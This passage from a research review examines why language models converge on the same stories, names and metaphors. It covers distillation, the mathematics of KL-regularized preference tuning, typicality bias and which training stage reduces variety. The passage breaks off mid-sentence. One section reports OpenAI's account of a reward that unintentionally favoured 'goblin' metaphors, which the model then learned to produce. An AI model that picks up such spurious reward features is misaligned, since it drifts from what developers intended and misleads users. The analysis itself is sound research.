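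Hamilton and Mimno suggest a different reason. Alignment training may push models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving the "safest" stories as the favourites. They present this as speculation and leave testing it to future work. The idea would explain why Olmo doesn't write fan fiction when nobody asks for it, but not why it chooses a lighthouse over a bakery or a railway station, which are just as safe.

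Word counts can't show that these particular stories caused the habit. Testing that would require removing them, repeating the post-training and asking the new model for stories. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes the study as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents, which is a stronger claim than Hamilton and Mimno make.

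A few thousand stories could still be more than enough to cause this repetition. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested how much a single training example can affect a model's output. They fine-tuned the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they planned to test. When they asked the resulting model for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, it already had a clear favourite for four of the five topics.

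The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data and retrained the model from the start. When the added metaphor used the comparison that was already the most popular, that comparison appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of the answers. When it used the sixth most popular, the share was only 1 to 12 per cent. A metaphor that compared time to a sandwich had no effect until the training data contained five to seven copies of it.

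If stories work like metaphors, a small number of lighthouse stories would be enough as long as the base model already leaned towards them. Nobody seems to have tested whether the base model has that leaning. The experiment used one small model and a few short metaphors, and writing a story involves far more choices than writing a metaphor.

### Poems with a topic, and stories beside human ones

The prompt "Write a story" doesn't specify a subject or style, so repetition might be much rarer when people ask for something specific. Matthews and Hamilton (2026) tested this with poetry in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models turn each combination into a request, so that the results wouldn't depend on one person's wording. Sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, then wrote 1.13 million poems.

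As with the stories, a few habits in the poems are common to all the models, but many are not. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems, and the smallest Ministral model, from the French company Mistral, used it in 65 per cent. Other habits are specific to one family of models. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26 to 53 per cent of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2 per cent. Ministral models began 16.8 per cent of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

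Models from different families sometimes write almost the same line. Given the same request for a haiku about incarceration, an Olmo model began with "Cold stone walls confine" and a Llama model with "Cold steel walls confine".

The poems also contain many different rhymes, but most of them appear rarely. Even the model with the smallest range, Qwen3 4B from the Chinese company Alibaba, used 9,817 different pairs of rhyming words. The most common 1 per cent of pairs account for 31 to 50 per cent of all the rhymes, depending on the model.

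In a collection of published human poems, the figure is 12 per cent. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human collection has 1,442 poems and each model wrote about 70,000. A larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its "top 1 per cent" also includes more pairs. Matthews and Hamilton warn about this difference in size, and note that the human collection has a different mix of forms and topics.

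D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, made a better-matched comparison of human and model stories. They took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, each with two human stories of 200 to 300 words, and had ten models each write two stories per prompt. Judges saw a reference story and two others written for the same prompt, and picked the one whose narrative was closer to the reference. Because people and models answered the same prompts, a shared prompt can't by itself explain why the models' stories are more alike than the human ones.

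Human judges compared 100 of these sets, and two judges of the same set agreed 86 per cent of the time. For all 53,240 sets, GPT-5 reduced each story to its themes, actions and outcome, and an embedding model compared the results. This automatic method agreed with the human judges 82 per cent of the time.

When a model's story was compared with one story by a person and one by a model, the person's story was the closer match only 9.2 to 16.8 per cent of the time. Even when the two model stories came from different models, the human judges chose the other model's story over the person's 91 per cent of the time, although this is based on just 28 sets.

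The researchers also measured how often a story was more similar to another story from the same source than to one from a different source. For most of the models, this happened 80 to 90 per cent of the time. For people, it happened 30.8 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected by chance, so a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. D K and Hatzel conclude that large models write something like an average story, with the human stories scattered around it.

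That last comparison isn't quite like for like, because it sets two stories by the same model against stories by many different people. The human stories had also received at least 100 upvotes, and readers may favour originality. These differences explain the agreement between different models less easily.

### How strongly models from different companies agree

The best-known evidence of such agreement comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and plotted the 1,250 answers by meaning. Most compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. For 100 open-ended requests based on real users' questions, the average embedding similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers shared exact phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your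 iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of phone cases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, confirmed that models often compare time to a river, but not that they often compare it to a weaver. They obtained the answers of 43 open-weight models from the original project and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 90.2 per cent of the answers, a thief in 4.5 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. In 750 new answers from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the river appeared in 80.5 per cent. The current version of the *Artificial Hivemind* paper describes the plot more cautiously, as having "two visually prominent regions".

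The similarity scores are weaker evidence than they look. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, so an average of 0.71 between two models could mean very little. But pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some agreement remains.

The original study also had no human answers to the same requests. The river is such an old comparison that people might well choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but dropped them because they suspected that most came from language models.

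*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided embeddings by asking for single words. It put 96 requests to 105 models from more than 20 developers, eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95 per cent of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time when asked simply to pick a word.

Parikh could compare the models with published surveys of people in 20 of the categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of people's. For trees, the figures were 95 and 31 per cent. The tasks differed slightly, because the people were American students who listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only the first item on each list. The gap is large enough that this difference probably doesn't matter much.

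### Shared web text, shared datasets and distillation

Jiang and colleagues don't establish why the models agree, but they mention shared data and contamination with model-written text as possible causes. The most basic overlap is in pretraining data, since every developer collects text from much the same web.

Base models provide some evidence for this. Fortier and colleagues gave three of them the opening "Sure! Happy to help. Here is a metaphor about time" and let them continue. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its answers, while Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85 per cent and Qwen3 did so in 76 per cent. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Parikh found something similar with single words. When choosing only among the chat models' most common answers, about six per category, the base models ranked the overall favourite first in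 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance.

Models trained on the same web text do not simply pick its most common words, however. In Parikh's data, the top answer was also the most frequent word in general English in only 14 of the 96 categories. Models named "potato" as their vegetable in only 4 of 828 answers, although it is a more common word than "carrot". "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. The models must share something closer to an estimate of what usually follows such a request. This also limits what Hamilton and Mimno's counts can rule out, because the rate of "lighthouse" in all fiction is weak evidence of its rate in stories that follow the words "Write a story".

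Web text can't easily explain why models use the name Elara so often. It is almost absent from the novels and the Reddit stories, yet Mozo Quesada and colleagues found it among the five most common names in models' stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Elias and Leo were the only other names in the top five in all four languages. Except for Leo in French, none of the models' top five names was in the top five of the official birth records. Even Leo made up 16.6 per cent of the characters in French stories, but 0.7 per cent of births.

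Hamilton and Mimno favour a second explanation, that the core words come from preference data "likely to have been used by all current models". Some of the datasets behind Olmo 3 are public, and anyone can train on them. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't disclose what they use, so the claim is a guess for three of the four models. A shared dataset might also explain the lighthouse, but probably not the keeper's name. Gemini uses "Elias" more than a thousand times as often as Claude, which would be unlikely if all four models had learned from the same few thousand stories.

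Distillation, the third candidate, fits the names better. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models from three companies to invent experts and found that each company's models had their own favourite names. Gemini 2.5 Flash named a scientist Aris Thorne in 93 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds. The GPT models' favourite was Elara Voss. Each model answered only 30 requests of each kind, but that is enough to show differences this large.

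The investigation began when Brzozowski and other colleagues were studying distillation, in this case models fine-tuned on text written by Claude, and kept finding the name Dr Elena Rodriguez. Earlier Claude models had used the name often, and it had entered the training data for five unrelated subjects. A stock name can therefore pass from one model to another without anyone intending it.

Something similar may have happened to Olmo. Its post-training data include ChatGPT conversations and other datasets whose names suggest that DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ generated them. GPT models often use the name Elara, which is also the most amplified name in Olmo's stories, so Olmo could have picked it up from an older GPT model. No one has traced the stories to confirm this.

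Models can learn from each other's answers without deliberate distillation, because those answers also end up on the web. Brzozowski and Chung found Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, another name Claude often uses, together on hundreds of web pages as volcano experts, podcast hosts and heroes of thrillers. They searched for these names, so the result doesn't show what share of the web is affected. Their study of Zenodo, a repository for research papers, gives stronger evidence. They collected 1,655 fake papers by searching for two journals that don't exist, rather than for the names, and Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77. Later models may learn such names in pretraining, so for any model trained on recent pages, it is hard to tell whether a name came from shared web text or from distillation.

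Parikh found that 56 of 93 models were closest in their unusual answers to another model from the same family, compared with about 43 expected from how often and how far each model strays from the most common answers. This suggests that shared lineage matters, but models in a family share pretraining data, post-training data and often each other's outputs, so the finding doesn't show which of these explains the similarity.

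Any of these routes could bring the same story to several companies' models, but they don't explain why Olmo mentions lighthouses 194 times as often as the stories it was trained on. That depends on what training does with an answer once the model has learned that the answer is acceptable.

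## How optimising for preferences concentrates probability

Preference tuning can turn a model's slight favourite into a near certainty, even if no rater rewards repetition. In the simplest case, a model is trained only to get high scores from the reward model, and it does best by always giving the highest-scoring answer. If several answers tie for the highest score, every way of dividing the probability between them scores equally well, including giving all of it to one.

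Developers add the KL penalty to stop the model from moving that far. RLHF then maximises the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π(y) is the new model's probability of giving answer y to a certain prompt, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and R(y) is the reward. This problem has an exact solution:

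$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, multiply each answer's reference probability by e to the power of its reward divided by beta, then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one. To see why no other model does better, rewrite the objective in terms of π*:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The second is smallest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only if the new model matches π* exactly. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

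In the fruit example, the reference probabilities were 50 per cent for apple, 30 for banana and 20 for mango. Suppose apple and banana each earn a reward of 1 and mango earns 2. With a beta of 1, the optimal probabilities are 37 per cent for apple, 22 for banana and 40 for mango. With a beta of 0.1, mango's probability rises to 99.98 per cent. In both cases, apple is still five-thirds as likely as banana, as it was before training.

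GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain both effects by comparing two answers. Dividing one optimal probability by the other cancels Z, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

### Equally good answers keep their old ratio

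If two answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero, and the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between them, whatever the value of beta. A rare joke therefore remains less likely than a common one that is just as good.

Suppose good jokes make up 40 per cent of the reference model's answers, and that the scarecrow joke accounts for 10 per cent of all answers and one fresh joke for 0.1 per cent. If training removes all the poor answers and rewards all the good ones equally, the two shares rise to 25 and 0.25 per cent, so the scarecrow joke is still 100 times as likely as the fresh one.

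This explains why preference tuning doesn't add variety, but not why it would reduce it. Among equally rewarded jokes, the optimal tuned model is exactly as varied as the reference model. If the reference model strongly favours one of them, the tuned model will too, and if it has 50 equally likely jokes, the tuned model will still have 50. Exact ties also occur mainly with checkable rewards. A reward model will hardly ever give two different jokes exactly the same score.

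### Tiny differences in reward

When two answers have different rewards, beta affects how strongly the optimum favours the one with the higher reward. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of two answers with the same reference probability and a reward difference of 0.1. At a beta of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the optimum makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

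A gap of 0.1 is very small. If the scores come from a reward model of the usual kind, it means that raters would choose the better joke 52.5 per cent of the time. With a beta of 1, the optimum would reproduce those odds, telling one joke 52.5 times for every 47.5 tellings of the other. A smaller beta raises the odds to the power 1/beta:

| Beta | How many times as likely the slightly better joke becomes |
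| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

These factors also depend on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. Whether a beta of 0.001 is extreme therefore depends on the rewards, and it is extreme when they run from 0 to 1 or differ by a few points.

The penalty is weak at that setting because even a model that always gives the same answer has a fairly small KL divergence from the reference model. If the reference model tells a joke 10 per cent of the time, a model that always tells it has a KL divergence of 2.3. At a beta of 0.001, this reduces the reward by 0.0023 points. Even for a joke that the reference model tells once in a million answers, the reduction is only 0.014 points.

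A larger beta preserves more of the reference model's variety, but also more of its bad answers. Two answers have similar probabilities only within a narrow range of intermediate beta values. GX-Chen and colleagues simulate a case in which a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1. The reference model gives the common answer 6.7 times as often. The two become equally likely at a beta of about 0.13. By their formula, the common answer is still 1.3 times as likely at 0.15, while the rarer one is 1.8 times as likely at 0.10 and about ten billion times as likely at 0.01. No single beta could make a large set of jokes equally likely unless their rewards happened to offset the differences in their reference probabilities.

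*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same solution to reach the opposite conclusion, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It points out that e to any power is positive, so every answer with some reference probability keeps some probability at the optimum. The conclusion holds if collapse means that answers become impossible, but that is a poor definition for a user who wants a new joke. A joke with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ would almost certainly not have come up even if a billion people had each asked for a joke every second since the Big Bang.

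### Would a different penalty help?

Both the direction of the KL divergence and the shape of the target distribution can affect how concentrated a model's outputs become. RLHF uses the divergence with the new model as the first argument. Textbooks call this direction "mode-seeking" because it often leads a simple model to settle on one peak of a complicated distribution, and they call the reverse direction "mass-covering". GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast arises when a model is too simple to match its target. A language model is flexible enough to match a target with many peaks in either direction.

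That shape depends jointly on the reward, the reference model, beta and the type of penalty. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that both directions of the penalty tend to concentrate the target on a single high-reward region under common settings, such as a small beta or equal rewards for correct answers. Switching direction is therefore not a reliable fix. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), at the same conference, put more weight on the choice of divergence, arguing that researchers training models with checkable rewards have overlooked alternatives to the mode-seeking penalty. The two positions are partly compatible because a different penalty produces a different target, though that target can also be narrow.

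### A preference for familiar text

Arbitrary differences between scores would probably make each company's model repeat different things. That fits the names in models' stories, where Gemini tends to use Elias and GPT tends to use Mara, but not the river metaphor that nearly all models share. In *Verbalized Sampling*, named after a prompting method, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025; not the Zhang behind NoveltyBench) offer a reason why the differences would favour the same outputs across companies. They argue that raters prefer the more familiar of two equally good texts, a tendency they call typicality bias.

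The idea comes from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. *Verbalized Sampling* measures how typical a text is by its log-probability under a base model, since pretraining makes common kinds of text probable. It then splits the reward into two parts:

$$R(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

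Here r_true is the answer's real merit and alpha is the strength of the bias. The original formula has another term for noise that depends only on the prompt, but it cancels out. Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,\exp\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad\gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The reference probability now has an exponent, gamma, which is greater than 1 whenever raters have any bias towards familiar text. When two answers have equal merit, training raises the ratio of their probabilities to the power gamma. This has the same effect on complete answers as lowering the temperature to 1/gamma.

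A better reward model wouldn't solve this problem, because it would learn the raters' bias more accurately. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also makes this point and adds that the effect persists as preference data grows.

### Measuring the bias

*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They calculated each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer in each pair the raters had found more helpful.

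Alpha was 0.57 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When one answer was more typical than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of being preferred were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high as when the two were equally typical. The researchers also fitted all 28,283 pairs, including those whose answers differed in correctness, and adjusted for that difference. This gave alphas of 0.46 and 0.49.

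The regression shows that raters reward something correlated with typicality, which may not be familiarity itself. Of two equally correct answers, one can be clearer, better organised or more complete, and a base model may well give clear prose a higher probability than clumsy prose. Alpha could therefore partly reflect real differences in quality. The ratings are also for helpfulness, so they are only indirect evidence about jokes and stories.

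A broader check in the paper's appendix tested five base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6 to 61.7 per cent of pairs. The paper describes this as 4 to 12 percentage points above chance, but its lowest figures are only about 2 points above, which is roughly the margin of error. The check also didn't hold correctness constant, so it is weaker evidence than the HelpSteer test.

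GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in one of the four datasets, so the pattern isn't confined to human raters. This matters because much preference data now comes from models. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), earlier research found that model judges seem to favour their own writing because they favour any text they find easy to predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* itself reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, and potentially much more repetitive than its base model's, but barely increases the model's preference for predictable text when it acts as a judge.

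### Three equally funny jokes

Suppose a reference model tells three equally funny jokes with probabilities of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05. Among answers that contain one of these jokes, the table shows each joke's share for different values of gamma. Gamma is 1 when there is no bias and 2 when alpha equals beta. An alpha of 0.57 and a beta of 0.1 give a gamma of 6.7.

| Gamma | First joke | Second joke | Third joke | Effective number of jokes |
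| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 43.5% | 34.8% | 21.7% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 52.9% | 33.9% | 13.2% | 2.4 |
| 6.7 | 81.0% | 18.2% | 0.8% | 1.4 |

In the last row, the third joke has almost disappeared, although it is as funny as the others and the reference model produced it half as often as the first.

The gamma of 6.7 is only an illustration, because the researchers fitted alpha to the average log-probability per token, while the formula for gamma uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of equal length, dividing alpha by the number of tokens corrects for this. If the three jokes are each 30 tokens long, gamma falls from 6.7 to about 1.2, and the shares become 45, 35 and 20 per cent, hardly different from those with no bias. At the same length, but with a beta of 0.01 instead of 0.1, gamma would be 2.9 and the shares 60, 32 and 8 per cent. The measured bias can therefore cause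 anything from a slight narrowing to a severe one, depending mainly on beta, which most companies don't publish.

The formula also assumes that the reference model for the tuning is the base model used to measure typicality. In practice, the reference model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning first. The bias would then pull the fine-tuned model towards the responses that are most probable under the base model, which may not be the ones most probable under the fine-tuned model.

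Sharpening concentrates probability only when some answers start out more likely than others. Suppose a model sets 10 per cent of its stories in a lighthouse and 5 per cent in each of 18 other places. A gamma of 2 would raise the lighthouse's share to 18 per cent, and a gamma of 6.7 would raise it to 85 per cent. If the lighthouse were one of 20 equally likely settings, no gamma would change its share. This mechanism could therefore explain Olmo's lighthouses only if they were already among the most common settings in its responses to "Write a story" before preference tuning.

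Parikh's single-word data moderately support this account. Base models and chat models had the same favourites far more often than chance would predict, but many favourites differed.

### Frequent answers get more training

In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either a 1 or a 2 at random. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Their formula for equal rewards predicts that, at the optimum, the probabilities of the two numbers would keep their original ratio. However, with ordinary training at betas from 0.001 to 0.03, every run but one ended with the model giving only one of the numbers, usually the 1, which the original model already preferred.

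The way training works offers an explanation. The model learns from answers that it generates itself, so a frequent answer gets more chances to be rewarded. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is enough to cause collapse. Their simplified model has one adjustable score for each possible answer and maximises the average reward without a penalty. If p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward, then

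$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Suppose joke A has a probability of 10 per cent and joke B has 5 per cent. Each earns a reward of 1, and all other answers, treated as a single bad answer, earn 0. The average reward is 0.15, so each joke has an advantage of 0.85. Each joke's score rises in proportion to its advantage times its probability, which is 0.085 for A and 0.0425 for B. A's score therefore rises twice as fast, and its lead grows.

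According to the equation, by the time 95 per cent of the answers are good, A makes up 86 per cent of the total and B 9 per cent, so A is about ten times as likely as B. When 99 per cent are good, A makes up about 95 per cent and B about 4 per cent. The KL-penalised optimum would have kept A twice as likely as B.

Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling the collapse inevitable. If every answer earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the equation would predict no change. In the example, A pulls ahead only because the model still gives some bad answers, and the change slows as those disappear. In real training, chance can also separate two equal answers. A joke that comes up more often in the early batches gets more training, which may be why some runs of the number experiment didn't end on the answer the model originally gave most often.

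The paper also states that the equation holds regardless of any KL penalty, but this is true only of the part of the update that comes from the reward. The penalty pulls in the other direction and, with a positive beta and unlimited training, would eventually restore the two-to-one ratio. If beta is very small, training may end long before that happens. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty, so their training has no such pull.

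Sinha and colleagues show the effect in a grid where a program can reach one goal by 35 routes and another, equally rewarded goal by 7. The program found both early in training, but nearly all its attempts eventually ended at the first, despite an added incentive for random behaviour. A joke that can be told in many ways might have a similar advantage over one that depends on exact wording, because every successful telling reinforces the same joke.

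An earlier forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, makes a related argument about a model that can continue "We had a" with "wedding" or "party". If "wedding" earns 1 and "party" earns 0.5, each new "wedding" can earn further reinforcement, and the model's score for "wedding" grows without limit. One commenter disputed this explanation and attributed the collapse to insufficient exploration, meaning the model stops trying alternatives too early. The post's main author later added that newer evidence had made him think RLHF is less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed, though he still considered the mathematics correct under its assumptions.

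### Training stops before the optimum

Developers stop training a chat model after a limited number of steps, before it reaches the optimum, so the formula's ratio of 10⁴³ isn't a forecast of how a trained model will behave. Sinha and colleagues list early stopping among the usual ways of limiting collapse. Once a joke is too rare to come up in training, the model gets no more direct feedback on it, whether the joke's probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻⁴³.

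GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory mainly concerns the final optimum, and one of their experiments shows that training can end far from it. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' requests with a reward model and tested it on creative questions. Two standard algorithms raised the average training reward from 10.9 to 14.8 and 15.6, but the average number of distinct answers barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88, with standard errors of about 0.25. An embedding-based measure of diversity fell more clearly, from 0.220 to about 0.19. The starting model was apparently already a chat model, so it may have had less variety to lose than a base model.

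The number experiment and the creative questions together suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. With only two acceptable answers, a model can try both thousands of times and drift all the way to one. A creative question has so many possible answers that a short training run can improve their general style without settling on any particular one. The theory identifies which answers training will favour much more reliably than it predicts how far the process will go. (GX-Chen and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues both propose changes to the reward that keep more answers in play.)

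### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit in commercial models to a reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy replies made up 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in the rest.

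The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explains part of this. To find the rest, OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers with either word. OpenAI hadn't intended to reward creatures, but the consistent difference in score was enough to teach the model to mention them.

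The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as goblins became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. Some of the model's answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become habits, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A reward can influence a later model through its training examples, even after the developer has removed the reward.

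OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to reduce mentions of goblins. The score comparison and the parallel increases are strong evidence that the reward was responsible, although the account doesn't describe a controlled test in which OpenAI trained the same model with and without it.

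Typicality bias probably doesn't explain the goblins, because a goblin metaphor is not the most familiar way to explain a software bug. Preference tuning can amplify any feature that consistently raises the reward, whether that feature is common or unusual.

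## Which training stage removes the variety

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) is an early and much-cited post by Janus, the pseudonym of a researcher who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture. Its original title ended with "due to RLHF", but the model Janus was describing had never been through RLHF. Janus compared that model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from the same year, with the older base model davinci. The newer model concentrated far more probability on its most likely next words, and it tended to repeat certain outputs depending on the kind of prompt.

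Janus then heard from several credible sources that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002, so Janus changed the post's title and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever it mentioned RLHF. OpenAI later said it had fine-tuned the model on answers written by people and on model answers that human raters had given 7 out of 7. It used RLHF only for the next version, text-davinci-003.

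The post is therefore evidence that supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's output. It doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause, though, because when developers train only on the top-rated answers, the model still learns to imitate what raters prefer, even without a reward model.

A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared the two OpenAI models and found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in its RLHF successor. In some cases, RLHF models spread probability more evenly across possible next words than base models did. One forum commenter who had worked with samples from both had the opposite impression. Outsiders couldn't settle the question with OpenAI's models because they didn't control the data or starting point of either model.

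### RLHF against supervised fine-tuning

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by training the models themselves. They started with Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and fine-tuned it on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then applied RLHF, using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons and a beta of 0.05. Each version wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1.

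The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied much less than the fine-tuned model's, whether measured by wording or by embedding distance. How often the summaries contradicted each other did not differ meaningfully between the two models. The same trends appeared in five sizes of OPT, an older family of Meta models.

They also measured variety across posts, using one summary of each. RLHF made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. To test whether the reward model's scoring was enough to explain this, they generated 16 summaries of each post with the fine-tuned model and kept the one that scored highest, with no further training. These summaries were at least about as varied across posts as the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones. The extra similarity therefore seems to come from training on the reward, and not simply from which summaries the reward model scores highly.

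Kirk and colleagues tried four values of beta from 0.01 to 1 and found that higher ones gave less variety, and generally worse summaries too. In theory, a higher beta should preserve more variety, because it holds the RLHF model closer to the more varied model it started from. The optimum of the reward formula can't explain this result, so something about how the training ran probably contributed.

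The experiment is good evidence that RLHF can remove variety, but it only measures the loss after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much variety fine-tuning had already removed from the base model. The fine-tuning data were also unusual by present standards, because the summaries came from many Reddit users. A model trained on the writing of thousands of people has more variety left for RLHF to remove than one trained on the output of another chat model.

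Kirk and colleagues also ran initial tests on models that follow general instructions and found no meaningful difference in variety between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. They suspected that their measures didn't work well on long answers. Another possible reason is that the fine-tuned model had learned from answers by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so its answers may already have lacked variety before its own RLHF began.

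### Why earlier studies blamed different stages

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) followed a series of models through each step of post-training. They separately measured each model's uncertainty about the next token and the variety of its complete answers. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-based tuning affected the two differently.

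These measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. One model picks at random from 50 memorised jokes, each 30 tokens long. The choice of joke carries 5.6 bits of uncertainty (a bit is a choice between two equally likely options), and every token after that choice is certain. Another model always tells the scarecrow joke, but has two equally likely words for each of the 30 positions, which adds up to 30 bits. The second model's wording has over five times as much uncertainty, even though its users always hear the same joke.

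Studies that measure different things on different tasks can therefore point to different stages. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony's team attributed the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step, while another group found the steepest drop at DPO when models write stories. In reasoning tasks, the loss begins earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that this stage improved a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt but sharply reduced its chance of solving it at least once in many attempts, and that reinforcement learning didn't reverse the reduction.

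A model can get better at solving problems in one attempt while getting worse at solving them in many. Suppose a model solves each problem half the time, at random. It scores 50 per cent with one attempt, and with 16 attempts it solves almost every problem at least once. A second model always gives the same answer to a given problem, and is right on 60 per cent of them. It scores higher with one attempt, but still solves only 60 per cent with 16.

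Other studies compare only base models with finished models, which can show that post-training reduces variety but not which stage is responsible. Karouzos and colleagues cite one such study, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025), for the result that base models produce more diverse outputs.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared the training stages in the most detail, using the published intermediate versions of Olmo 3. They tested 13 models with 7 billion parameters each on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about values. For most tasks they used 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times. They mainly measured the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt.

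All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1 for the base model. The base model's scores are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use, so the losses of variety could be larger or smaller at another setting.

Apart from the base model itself, the models belong to three lineages:

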